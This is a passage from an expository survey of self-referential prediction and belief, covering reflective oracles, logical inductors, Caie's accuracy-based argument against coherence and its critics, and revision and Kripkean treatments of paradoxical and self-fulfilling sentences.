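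The definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require this randomness. Such a player randomises only when two moves have exactly equal value, and economists had argued that exact ties are too rare for players to learn an equilibrium in this way. In this theory, the oracle is free to assign outputs to programs that never halt. Those programs contribute to each player's beliefs, so the assigned outputs can make the two moves exactly equal in value.

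The result assumes that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for players in general but sensible for an agent that predicts itself, such as Self-AIXI, which another group proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI uses a model of its own behaviour to predict its future moves instead of planning them, and chooses the present move with the best predicted outcome. The convergence results for Self-AIXI assumed that the strategies in its self-model included its actual strategy, but the 2023 paper did not construct any class of strategies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds for the class given by a reflective oracle.

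Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that form beliefs about a "universe" that includes themselves, and that predict both what they will observe and what they will do. When such an agent plays against an identical copy, its choice is evidence about the copy's choice, so it can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, expecting the copy to do the same.

They also propose a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers whether a single predictor gives the next bit, after a certain history, a probability greater than p. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs in a certain class that can consult this same oracle. Once a program gets stuck running forever, it contributes nothing more, so the oracle no longer invents outputs for it. Unlike agents that use an ordinary reflective oracle, however, these agents must all start from the same prior beliefs and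 can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Planning is limited because a program must fix a maximum number of queries for each output bit before it starts making them.

### A predictor that builds on its own forecasts

The mixtures in these theories come from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits. It weights every hypothesis that a program can express, favoring shorter programs, and updates the weights as the bits arrive. The best predictor of this kind is harder to compute than the computable hypotheses it learns, so a hypothesis cannot, in general, refer to the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that an ordinary oracle with fixed answers doesn't help, because it makes both the hypotheses and the predictor more powerful, and the predictor is still harder to compute than the hypotheses.

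A reflective oracle closes the gap. The optimal predictor is then itself one of the hypotheses, and other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Kusum uses this to solve a problem about rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. One would expect a good predictor to learn the rule for the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane found that the standard Solomonoff predictor can fail to do so. They chose the odd bits using the predictor's own forecasts, in such a way that at infinitely many even positions it gives the correct bit a probability well below 1. (A normalised version, whose probabilities always sum to 1, does learn the rule.)

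With the reflective oracle, we can construct a hypothesis ν that predicts the even bits by the rule and copies the optimal predictor's forecasts for the odd bits. Because ν is in the class, the predictor can never do much worse than ν. If k is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus a constant, then for every finite sequence the predictor assigns at least 2^−k times the probability that ν assigns. The two agree on every odd bit, and ν gives each even bit probability 1. The factors for the odd bits cancel, which leaves

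(product of the predictor's probabilities for the actual even bits) ≥ 2^−k.

If k is 100, for example, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times in the infinite sequence. Its probabilities for the correct even bits must approach 1, however anyone chooses the odd bits. Kusum proves similar results for rules that give only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for the next bit.

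The same method shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if it makes forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7 infinitely often, the proportion of those bits that are 1 gets arbitrarily close to this range. This includes the sequence in which each bit is 1 exactly when the predictor gives it a probability below 1/2, which is the original light repeated forever. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.49, all the corresponding bits would be 1, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same problem would arise with infinitely many forecasts above 0.51, since those bits would all be 0. The forecasts therefore converge to 1/2 and the light is on about half the time in the long run, although each single forecast is still wrong in the strict sense.

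### The trading criterion for logical inductors

Logical inductors behave in much the same way, without an oracle. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat Pₙ(φ), the probability of φ on day n, as the price of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

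A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits, where "efficient" means that the strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

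For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share every day. It could lose money only until deduction proves the sentence, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day, so this market is not a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, a trader could buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment.

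A trader's orders must also be continuous functions of the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "My price today is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price. It would always be right, and no price would stop it trading. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this restriction to seeing prices with only finite precision.

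Their algorithm uses this property to set the prices. On day n it combines the first n traders from a list of all efficient ones, limiting each trader's losses and giving less weight to those later in the list. It then tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2^−n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the many-dimensional version of the argument that a continuous response function has a fixed point. The combined trader's total gains are therefore less than $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

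### Self-knowledge and paradoxical sentences

The sentences can describe the inductor's own prices, since these are the output of a computation. Writing such a sentence down does not require carrying out the computation. The self-knowledge theorem applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can generate efficiently. Take an interval from a to b and a margin δₙ that shrinks to 0 as slowly or as quickly as one likes, provided it is efficiently computable. There is then an error εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

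- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b") is greater than 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b") is less than εₙ.

The inductor therefore comes to believe true statements about its present prices and to disbelieve false ones. Under the 2013 principle, an agent was certain of such statements from the start. The inductor is only approximately certain, and the theorem doesn't cover prices within δₙ of an endpoint.

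To test the inductor on the analogue of the liar, Garrabrant and colleagues choose a rational number p between 0 and 1 and define, for each day n, a sentence

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

Each χₙ is true exactly when its own price on day n, Pₙ(χₙ), is below p. By the paradox-resistance theorem, this price converges to p as n grows.

The traders' incentives show why. Let p be 0.8. If the price of a day's sentence is 70 cents that day, the sentence is true, and a trader can buy a share and make 30 cents once deduction has computed that price and confirmed the sentence. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents. The trader limits its risk by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next. If prices were at or below 70 cents, or at or above 90 cents, on infinitely many days, one of these strategies would make unlimited profits. The same argument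 works for any other distance from 80 cents, so the price must approach 80 cents.

The strategy stops working when the price is very near 80 cents. The sentence is true at a price of 0.79999 and false at 0.80001, but a trader whose orders change continuously with the price has to place almost the same order at both. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the resulting price as one that looks, under any efficient inspection, 80% likely to be slightly below 0.8 and 20% likely to be slightly above. The sentences' actual truth values partly support this description, since another of their theorems implies that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8, although it does not guarantee that the proportion settles there.

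"Logical Induction" illustrates the result with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner and asks what probability you assign to the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this ...". Your credence ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell what the scanner will show.

Unlike the liar, each of these sentences has a truth value. χ₁₀₀ is about its own price on day 100, and the computation of that price has finished by day 101. On later days, its price approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Each sentence's price is near p only on the day the sentence is about, but the sequence remains a challenge because each day brings a new sentence.

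A logical inductor also defers to its own future prices, roughly as van Fraassen's reflection principle requires. In simplified form, the self-trust theorem states that the inductor's present expectation for φ, given that its later price for φ will be above p, is approximately p or higher. This simplified version would fail for the sentence "My price on that later day will be below 0.5", which is certainly false if the later price is 0.5 or more. The exact theorem therefore replaces "above p" with a condition that takes effect gradually as the price rises through a small interval. Given only that its later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

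### What holds only in the limit

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows. The price of each fixed sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent and give probability 1 to every theorem. On any particular day, however, the prices may break the laws of probability. The inductor may also be badly wrong about itself, and the self-knowledge theorem gives no bound on how many days pass before this error becomes small.

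In general, no such date can be computed for provable sentences. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ and every margin of error, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is provable. We could then test whether φ is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a later day on which the price violates the guarantee. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two searches would therefore always end, giving us a general method for deciding what is provable, and no such method exists.

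The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify this order. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The cost of computing each theory

Kripke's theory and the revision theory are easy to apply to a small set of sentences that refer only to one another. With N sentences, at most N rounds of Kripke's construction can add a value, because each sentence gets a value only once. A revision sequence must start repeating within 2^N stages, because there are only 2^N hypotheses. For 20 sentences, that is about a million stages, which an ordinary computer can handle.

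If the language contains arithmetic, no algorithm can compute which sentences either theory counts as true. Sentences of plain arithmetic do not contain "true", so Kripke's construction settles all of them in the first round, and a revision sequence gives them their correct values from stage 1. A list of Kripke's grounded truths, or of the sentences that are stably true in every revision sequence, would therefore include every truth of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out these truths. Such a formula exists for every limit-computable set, so neither list can be limit-computable. A halting oracle would not be enough to produce either list, nor would a stronger oracle that decides whether programs with a halting oracle stop.

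| What one wants to compute | Cost |
|---|---|
| Kripke's least fixed point for N sentences about one another | At most N rounds that add verdicts |
| A revision sequence for N sentences about one another | At most 2^N stages before it repeats |
| Either theory for a language with arithmetic | Not even limit-computable |
| The answers of a suitable reflective oracle | Limit-computable |
| A logical inductor's prices on a given day | Computable, but impractically slow |

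Reflective oracles and logical inductors require smaller sacrifices partly because their task is narrower. A reflective oracle only answers questions about the outputs of programs. A logical inductor does not have to settle every truth of arithmetic, even in the limit, where it still assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute.

Limit-computability also guarantees only that a program approximating a reflective oracle will eventually settle on the right answer to each query. The program can give wrong answers for a long time before then, and a second program that relied on those early answers to predict itself could be wrong too. By contrast, the self-knowledge and paradox-resistance theorems apply to the prices a logical inductor has computed by day n, not to the values those prices approach.

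## What to predict when the prediction makes itself false

A reflective oracle or a logical inductor gives a self-defeating event a probability at or very near the event's threshold. Philosophers of rational belief have given other answers. Their main test case has the same structure as the first light, which has a threshold of 1/2. No credence is correct in that case, but some are less accurate than others. Much of the debate is about whether the forecaster should pick the credence that will turn out to be least wrong.

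One way to measure the error of a set of credences is to add up the squared differences between each credence and its sentence's truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used measures of this kind to argue that credences should be coherent. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a squared error of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 1/2 in each have an error of 0.5 either way. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with less error however things turn out, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

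### Caie's argument for incoherence

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that this comparison goes wrong when the credences affect the facts. Consider three pairs of credences about the light:

| Credence in "on" | Credence in "off" | Error if the light is on | Error if it is off | What the light does | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | off | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.125 | 0.125 | on | 1.125 |
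| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | off | 0.5 |

By Joyce's standard the second pair is better than the first, because its error is smaller whether the light is on or off. But a forecaster with the second pair would turn the light on, and would then be much further from the truth than a forecaster with the first. Caie concluded that only the last column matters, and that an agent should minimise the error its credences would have if it adopted them.

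The first pair does this. If the credence in "on" is below 1/2, the light turns on, and the error for "on" alone is more than 0.25. If the credence is 1/2 or more, the light stays off, and the error for "on" is at least 0.25, with the minimum at exactly 1/2. The forecaster can then have credence 1 in "off" at no further cost. A coherent forecaster cannot, because its two credences must sum to 1, and the best it can achieve is 0.5. Accuracy therefore seems to favour credences that sum to 1.5. (Campbell-Moore, whose thesis sets out the argument, averages the errors instead of adding them, which halves both figures and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

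If Caie is right, theories that keep credences coherent describe an agent that is less rational than it could be. Campbell-Moore accepts that neither her Kripkean models nor her revision sequences could represent the credences Caie recommends.

### Where the rule leads

Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's rule gives strange results in other cases. Suppose the circuit instead turns the light on when the credence is at most 1/2, so that exactly 1/2 now turns it on. The best pair becomes 1/2 in "on" and 0 in "off", so changing what happens at a single point moves the credence in "off" from 1 to 0.

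This case also weakens another of Caie's arguments against coherence, that it conflicts with introspection, because an agent that follows his rule can lose both. Let δ be a sentence that is true if and only if the agent's credence in δ is at most 1/2. Caie's rule recommends a credence of exactly 1/2. The agent then meets the condition stated in δ but is only half confident that it does, which is a failure of introspection.

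The rule can also require different credences in two obviously equivalent sentences, as Benja Fallenstein, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, pointed out to Campbell-Moore. Take the Probabilistic Liar, π, and the longer sentence "π, and snow is either white or not white". If these are the only two sentences considered, error is smallest with credence 1/2 in π and 0 in the longer sentence. Both sentences are then false. The credence in π has to stay at 1/2 to keep π false, but neither sentence's truth depends on the credence in the longer one, so that credence can drop to 0.

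If we don't assume that credences are between 0 and 1, the rule can even require negative ones. For a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is above −1/4 and below 1/2, the best credence is −1/4, with an error of 0.0625. We can forbid negative credences, but then we need a reason other than accuracy for the limits of 0 and 1.

A further problem is that the recommendation depends on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Two pairs compete:

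- Credences of 0.5 and 0 have a squared error of 0.25 and an absolute error of 0.5.
- Credences of 0.6 and 0.2 have a squared error of 0.2 and an absolute error of 0.6.

The sentence is true in both cases, and each measure ranks a different pair higher. She proves that most pairs of measures give different results for some sentence. Joyce's argument, by contrast, leads to coherence under a wide class of measures.

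These results don't refute Caie, since someone who thinks that adopting a belief is an act, and that we should judge acts by their outcomes, can accept them all. But they show that the rule is a poor guide for an agent that has to reason with its credences, because reasoning depends on treating equivalent sentences alike.

### Accuracy from where the agent now stands

The philosophers Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reject the idea that belief is this kind of act. They hold that credences are good to the extent that they fit the world, and that changing the world to fit a credence doesn't make the credence any better. Campbell-Moore agrees and uses the agent's current credences to assess how accurate various credences are.

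Suppose the forecaster currently has credence 1/3 in "on" and 2/3 in "off". There are three ways to choose the most accurate credences:

- Caie's rule selects 1/2 and 1, because of what would happen if the forecaster adopted them.
- An ordinary expected value, which weights the two possible outcomes by the current credences, selects the current credences of 1/3 and 2/3.
- A forecaster that knows its own credence is 1/3 can work out that the light is on. The most accurate credences are then 1 and 0.

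Arguments about accuracy usually use the ordinary expected value, but Campbell-Moore thinks it ignores what agents know about themselves. Suppose Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Her credences are coherent, so if she uses them to calculate expected error, no other credences have a smaller one. Yet she is wrong about her own mind, because her credence in heads is actually 0. Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the last method.

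For the light, this method moves the credence in "on" back and forth between 1 and 0 and never settles. Each step is the same as a step of the revision theory based on possible worlds, so Campbell-Moore has found a reason for that theory's rule, which is that the rule moves the agent to whatever is most accurate given its present state. The method also fits her Kripkean ranges if we count a sentence without a value as 0 when estimating the lower end of a range and as 1 when estimating the upper end. Both ends are then already the most accurate at a fixed point, so the agent has no reason to move.

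This reply removes the argument for credences that sum to 1.5, but it also means that a forecaster who must have a single credence always has a reason to change it.

### Bets that lose for certain

A traditional argument for coherence uses bets instead of accuracy. An agent with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. With the light, a coherent agent can face a certain loss too. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the light turns on, and the forecaster buys or sells it at its own credence. At a credence of 0.6, it buys the ticket for 60 cents, the light stays off, and it loses the 60 cents. At 0.3, it sells the ticket for 30 cents, the light turns on, and it pays out $1, losing 70 cents. The smallest certain loss on this ticket is 50 cents, at a credence of 1/2.

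Caie suggested that an agent that cannot avoid a loss should minimise it. But no pair of credences minimises the loss on every combination of bets. With 1/2 in "on" and 1 in "off", the forecaster loses 50 cents on a ticket for "on" and nothing on a ticket for "off". It also loses 50 cents if it buys both, because it would pay $1.50 for them and exactly one will pay $1. With 1/2 in each, it breaks even on the two together but can lose 50 cents on either one alone. Campbell-Moore shows that minimising the average loss on single $1 tickets amounts to Caie's accuracy rule with absolute errors in place of squared ones. Different credences can minimise the two kinds of error, so a forecaster that minimises its squared error may not minimise its losses.

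She recommends that the agent not bet at its credences in such cases. An agent that knows it has credence 0 in "on" also knows that the light will turn on, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the ticket. The light depends on the agent's credence and not on the price it pays, so the agent no longer has to lose money. Philosophers already accept that fair prices and credences can differ, for example when the bookmaker knows more than the agent.

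If the agent changed its credence to match the price, its credence would be 1, the light would stay off, and the fair price would fall to 0. Campbell-Moore suggests that the agent should perhaps accept the difference between its credence and the price. This works only if the circuit reads a number that the agent does not act on. She also mentions a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's own fair betting price for it is below 1/2. For that sentence, separating prices from credences recreates the original problem with prices.

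### Suspending judgment

Bowen argues that a forecaster facing the Probabilistic Liar should suspend judgment instead of choosing a single number. People usually discuss suspended judgment as an alternative to outright belief or disbelief, but she argues that it also has a place among credences. She treats it as a definite attitude and represents it by imprecise credences. This gives her a principled reason to relax the demand for coherence, since the forecaster no longer needs a single probability for every sentence.

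Suspending judgment leads to a new problem, which philosophers call revenge because it uses a solution's own vocabulary against it. Suppose a circuit turns the light on if the forecaster's credence is below 1/2 or if the forecaster suspends judgment. A forecaster that knows it is suspending judgment can now be certain that the light will turn on, but if it becomes certain, the light stays off. Bowen replies to problems of this kind that a rational agent can have indeterminate attitudes, so that there is no fact about which attitude it has. This defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but the circuit must still respond in some way to the agent's state.

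Campbell-Moore starts with indeterminacy in a later chapter, in Nicolai and Stern's collection *Modes of Truth* (2021). In her example, a traveller knows that if they are at least 50% confident of remembering their passport, they will get on with other things and forget it, and that otherwise they will worry and so remember it. Campbell-Moore represents an indeterminate credence by a set of numbers, none of which is definitely the traveller's credence. To test a set, she revises each number in it separately. A credence of 0 would make the traveller remember, so it is revised to 1, and a credence of 1 would make the traveller forget, so it is revised to 0. Revising the set {0, 1} therefore gives the same set, which means that the set supports itself although neither of its members does.

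The set {0, 1} is the only one that passes the test. The full range from 0 to 1 fails because every number in it revises to 0 or 1, so the numbers in between have no support. In her earlier Kripkean theory, by contrast, π gets the whole range. A traveller with the set {0, 1} definitely does not have a credence of 1/2.

Indeterminacy can be less extreme. In another of the chapter's examples, a golfer is 99% sure that a shot is an ordinary one with a 50% chance of success, and thinks there is a 1% chance that its success depends on confidence the way the passport does. If the golfer's credence in success is below 1/2, the overall probability is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and otherwise it is 0.495. The only set that supports itself is {0.495, 0.505}. A slight suspicion that a prediction will defeat itself therefore makes the prediction only slightly less precise.

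For some revision rules, no set of credences stays the same when each member is revised. One such rule changes 0 to 1 and halves every other credence. The chapter in Nicolai and Stern's collection deals with this by letting the set also include numbers that the revised members approach but never reach. The set containing 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on then passes, because the halved credences approach 0. With this allowance, Campbell-Moore proves that every revision rule has at least one set that supports itself. However, imprecise answers can pass her test even when a precise one exists. If Alice's boss promotes her with chance 1 − x when her credence is x, a credence of 0.5 passes, but so does the set {0.2, 0.8}.

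### A threshold of 0.8

A threshold of 1/2 hides some of the disagreement, because 1/2 is both the threshold and the average of a credence that alternates between 0 and 1. If the event instead happens exactly when the credence is below 0.8, the threshold is 0.8 but the average is still 1/2.

| Approach | Credence, threshold 1/2 | Credence, threshold 0.8 | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
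| Probabilistic reflection | 1/2 | 0.8 | Never, if a device reads the number exactly |
| Reflective oracle | 1/2 | 0.8 | In 1/2 or 0.8 of runs |
| Logical inductor | Approaches 1/2 | Approaches 0.8 | The proportion keeps returning close to the threshold |
| Kripke, strong Kleene rules | Range from 0 to 1 | Range from 0 to 1 | Depends on how the device treats a range |
| Kripke, self-supporting sets | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | Depends on how the device treats a set |
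| Revision, copying the last outcome | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1 | At half of the stages |
| Revision, copying the frequency so far | Approaches 1/2 | Approaches 0.8 | At 1/2 or 0.8 of the stages |
| Caie's rule | 1/2, with 1 in the negation | No best credence | Never for 1/2 |

The two kinds of revision now give different results. If the credence copies the last outcome, a credence of 0 makes the event happen and a credence of 1 prevents it, wherever the threshold is. The event therefore happens half the time, and the credences average 1/2 even though the threshold is 0.8. The agent's squared error is also 1, the maximum, at every stage.

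If the credence instead always equals the event's frequency so far, starting from 0, it goes 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5. At 4/5 the event fails, and the credence falls to 2/3 before rising again through 5/7, 3/4 and 7/9 to 4/5. The event fails once in every five stages, so its frequency approaches 0.8. The squared error approaches 0.04 at the four stages where the event happens and is 0.64 at the stage where it fails, so the average approaches 0.16.

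In the last row, Caie's rule gives no answer, because no credence minimises the error. Below 0.8 the event happens, and if the credence in the negation is 0, the error falls towards 0.04 as the credence rises towards 0.8. At 0.8 the event fails, and the error is at least 0.64. So for any credence below 0.8, a higher one that is still below 0.8 has a smaller error. The rule had an answer at a threshold of 1/2 only because the lowest error at the threshold, 0.25, is also the value the error approaches as the credence rises towards 1/2.

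### Exact and noisy readings

Several approaches in the table recommend a credence of 0.8, but this is a bad answer when the device reads the credence exactly. The event then doesn't happen, so the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. A credence of 0.79 has an error of 0.21² = 0.0441, and one of 0.799 has an error of about 0.0404. Every credence above 0.2 and below 0.8 has a smaller error than 0.8 does.

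The approaches that recommend 0.8 all assume that nothing can distinguish a credence of exactly 0.8 from one very slightly below it. Under the reflection principle, the agent cannot distinguish them. A reflective oracle answers at random at the threshold, and a logical inductor's traders must place almost the same bets just above and just below it.

A device with a small random error satisfies this assumption without any special logic. Suppose it adds to the credence a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −0.01 to 0.01, and turns the light on if the result is below 0.8. The light is then certain to turn on for credences up to 0.79 and certain to stay off from 0.81. In between, the response function is

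r(p) = (0.81 − p) ÷ 0.02.

Setting r(p) = p gives p = 0.81 ÷ 1.02, which is about 0.794. A forecaster with this credence is correct in the ordinary sense, since the light turns on in about 79.4% of runs. If the random amount is at most 0.001 in either direction, the correct credence is about 0.7994, and it approaches 0.8 as the noise shrinks.

Caie's question remains even with noise. The correct credence of 0.794 has an expected squared error of about 0.16, because the forecaster cannot know how any single run will turn out. A credence of 0.79 makes the light certain to turn on, so its error is only 0.0441, but it is incorrect because the true chance is then 1. With a threshold of 1/2 and the same noise, this conflict does not arise, because the correct credence of 1/2 has an expected error of 0.25 and no other credence has a smaller one. Discussions that use only the threshold of 1/2 therefore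 leave out the difference between being correct and having a small error.

An experiment could settle the part of the dispute that is about the device. Researchers would give it 0.79, 0.7999 and 0.8 many times each and record how often the light turns on. If the same number sometimes turns the light on and sometimes does not, the reading is noisy, and there may be a correct credence that can be found by matching credences to frequencies. If the light always turns on at 0.7999 and never at 0.8, the reading is exact for all practical purposes, and 0.8 is the wrong number to announce.

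The other part is about what the credence is for, which measuring the device cannot settle. Someone who uses the forecast as the chance of the event needs 0.794. At 0.79 the light is certain to turn on, but a reader who takes that number at face value would expect it to stay off about one time in five. Someone who only wants the smallest error, or whose pay or training rewards small errors, should choose 0.79. If the device reads the credence exactly, no number can be used as the chance of the event. The forecaster can still choose 0.79 and state separately that the light will turn on, as long as the device reads only the number.

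## Whether a belief must rest on something outside itself

A self-defeating prediction has no correct credence, a self-fulfilling one has several, and some other circular sentences have exactly one consistent set of truth values, although nothing outside the sentences supports it. The theories differ on whether an agent may adopt values that lack outside support. Someone who follows Kripke's least fixed point accepts only grounded values, which are reached by working upward from sentences that do not mention truth or belief, and regards any others as arbitrary. The revision theory and the probabilistic theories allow any assignment that reproduces itself when re-evaluated.

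### When 0 and 1 both confirm themselves

For the self-fulfilling sentence "My credence in this sentence is at least 1/2", Kripke's least fixed point assigns no truth value, while the 2013 reflection principle and reflective oracles permit credences of 0, 1/2 and 1 and give no rule for choosing among them. Revision based on possible worlds moves a starting credence of 0.6 to 1 and a starting credence of 0.4 to 0, where it stays. A logical inductor arrives at a single price, but more than one price may pass its test. The price it adopts can depend on the order in which it tries them, and its inventors did not specify that order.

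Kripke considered any truth value for the truth-teller arbitrary. Walsh describes an infinite collection of sentences such that, for any finite number of them, every combination of "true", "false" and "neither" occurs in some fixed point. An agent that insisted on calling each of ten such sentences true or false could choose among 1,024 sets of opinions, and no observation would favour one over another.

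Researchers in AI met the same problem in autoepistemic logic, which Robert Moore introduced in 1985 to describe an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. If the agent's only premise is "If I believe that the door is locked, then it is locked", Moore's definition allows two complete sets of beliefs. In one, the agent believes that the door is locked and uses this belief to conclude that it is. In the other, it has no opinion about the door. *Implementing Default and Autoepistemic Logics via the Logic of GK* (2014) describes beliefs of the first kind as "unfounded, self-justifying" and not always desirable. Stricter versions of the logic accept a belief only if the agent can derive it without first assuming that it has that belief. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) calls it naive to expect one unequivocal formalisation, given how much trouble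 self-reference has caused for theories of truth.

In the door example, the premise may have been true only because the agent had no belief about the door. Once the agent lets the premise support itself, the agent can end up believing that an open door is locked.

The reversed light, however, turns on exactly when the announced probability is at least 1/2, so announcing 0 or 1 makes that announcement correct. The forecaster has no evidence for either number beforehand, and accuracy does not help it choose, since both have an error of 0. In the example of the newspaper's AI and the bank run, the correct predictions were 1/10, 3/5 and 9/10. A correct prediction p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 for these three. The prediction of 3/5 is therefore the least accurate, but the other two are equally accurate, even though the bank will probably survive under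 one and probably fail under the other. More evidence about the depositors would not settle the choice, because the prediction determines what they do. The choice has to depend on which outcome is better, although training may push a system towards one prediction without anyone having chosen it.

Sometimes an agent can avoid choosing, because the question it cares about has the same answer either way. Löwe gives an example with four sentences:

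- W: X is false.
- X: W is false.
- Y: Exactly one of W and X is true.
- Z: Exactly one of W, X and Y is true.

Either W or X could be the true one, but Y is true and Z is false in both cases. Walsh calls sentences like Y and Z "inevitable", meaning that some fixed point makes them true and none makes them false, or the other way round. They are still ungrounded, and the least fixed point gives them no value. Revision agrees with ordinary reasoning about Z but not always about Y. If W and X start with the same value, they keep changing together, so Y becomes false and stays false. Z also ends up false, but not for the reason an ordinary reasoner would give.

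### Three sentences with one solution

Now let A, B and C be three new sentences:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

If A, B and C are each either true or false, A and B must have the same truth value. C requires them to differ, so C is false. B is therefore true, and so is A. This is the only consistent assignment.

Kripke's construction never reaches it. At the start no sentence has a value, so A and B remain undefined. C also remains undefined, because it is an "and" sentence with two undefined parts. Every later round gives the same result.

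The solution does appear in a larger fixed point, and no fixed point gives A, B or C the opposite value. All three are also intrinsic in Kripke's sense, so they have their intuitive values in the largest intrinsic fixed point, which combines all the intrinsic verdicts. The logician Melvin Fitting points out that the truth-teller still has no truth value there. Someone who objects only to arbitrary choices could therefore adopt this fixed point instead of the least one.

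The revision theory can start from eight hypotheses about the three sentences. In the table, TFF means that A is true, and B and C are false.

| Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | TTF | TTF | TTF | TTF |
| TTT | TFF | FTF | TTT | TFF |
| TFF | FTF | TTT | TFF | FTF |
| FTF | TTT | TFF | FTF | TTT |
| FFF | FTF | TTT | TFF | FTF |
| FFT | FFF | FTF | TTT | TFF |
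| TFT | FFF | FTF | TTT | TFF |
| FTT | TFT | FFF | FTF | TTT |

Only the first sequence contains the solution, because it starts there. The other seven end up cycling through TTT, TFF and FTF. If we use the frequency of truth as a probability, these seven sequences give 2/3 for A and B and 1/3 for C.

Going beyond the finite stages helps only under some limit policies. At stage ω, Herzberger's policy makes all three sentences not true, and Gupta's original policy restores their starting values. Both lead back into the cycle. Belnap's policy allows the sequence to move to TTF at ω but does not require it. The "fully varied" sequences must reach TTF at some stage and then stay there.

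Campbell-Moore's policy of preserving closed properties has the opposite effect here and prevents the agent from ever correcting a bad start. "A, B and C are in one of the three states of the cycle" is a closed property, so a sequence that has entered the cycle must still be in it at every limit stage.

### A second solution in probabilities

Replacing "true" with "has probability above 1/2", and "false" with "does not have probability above 1/2", turns the three sentences into programs that consult a reflective oracle. Program A, for instance, asks whether B outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Let a, b and c be the chances that the oracle answers yes to this question about A, B and C. The oracle randomises separately for each query, so the chances that the programs output 1 are

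Pr(A) = b, Pr(B) = 1 − c, Pr(C) = (1 − a) × b.

The earlier solution still works. If the oracle always answers yes about A and B and no about C, the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0, which agree with the answers.

But the oracle also permits all three probabilities to be 1/2. Every question is then about an exact tie, so the oracle may give any answer. Suppose it always answers no about A, and answers yes half the time about B and half the time about C. Then a = 0 and b = c = 1/2, and all three formulas give 1/2.

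These are the only two solutions:

- If Pr(B) is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes about B, which makes Pr(A) equal to 1. It must then answer yes about A, so Pr(C) is 0, and this is the earlier solution.
- If Pr(B) is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no about B, so C never outputs 1. The oracle must then answer no about C, which makes Pr(B) equal to 1, a contradiction.
- If Pr(B) is exactly 1/2, then c is 1/2. The oracle may randomise about C only if Pr(C) is also 1/2, so b must be at least 1/2. If b were larger, Pr(A) would be above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes about A, and Pr(C) would be 0. So b is 1/2 and a is 0.

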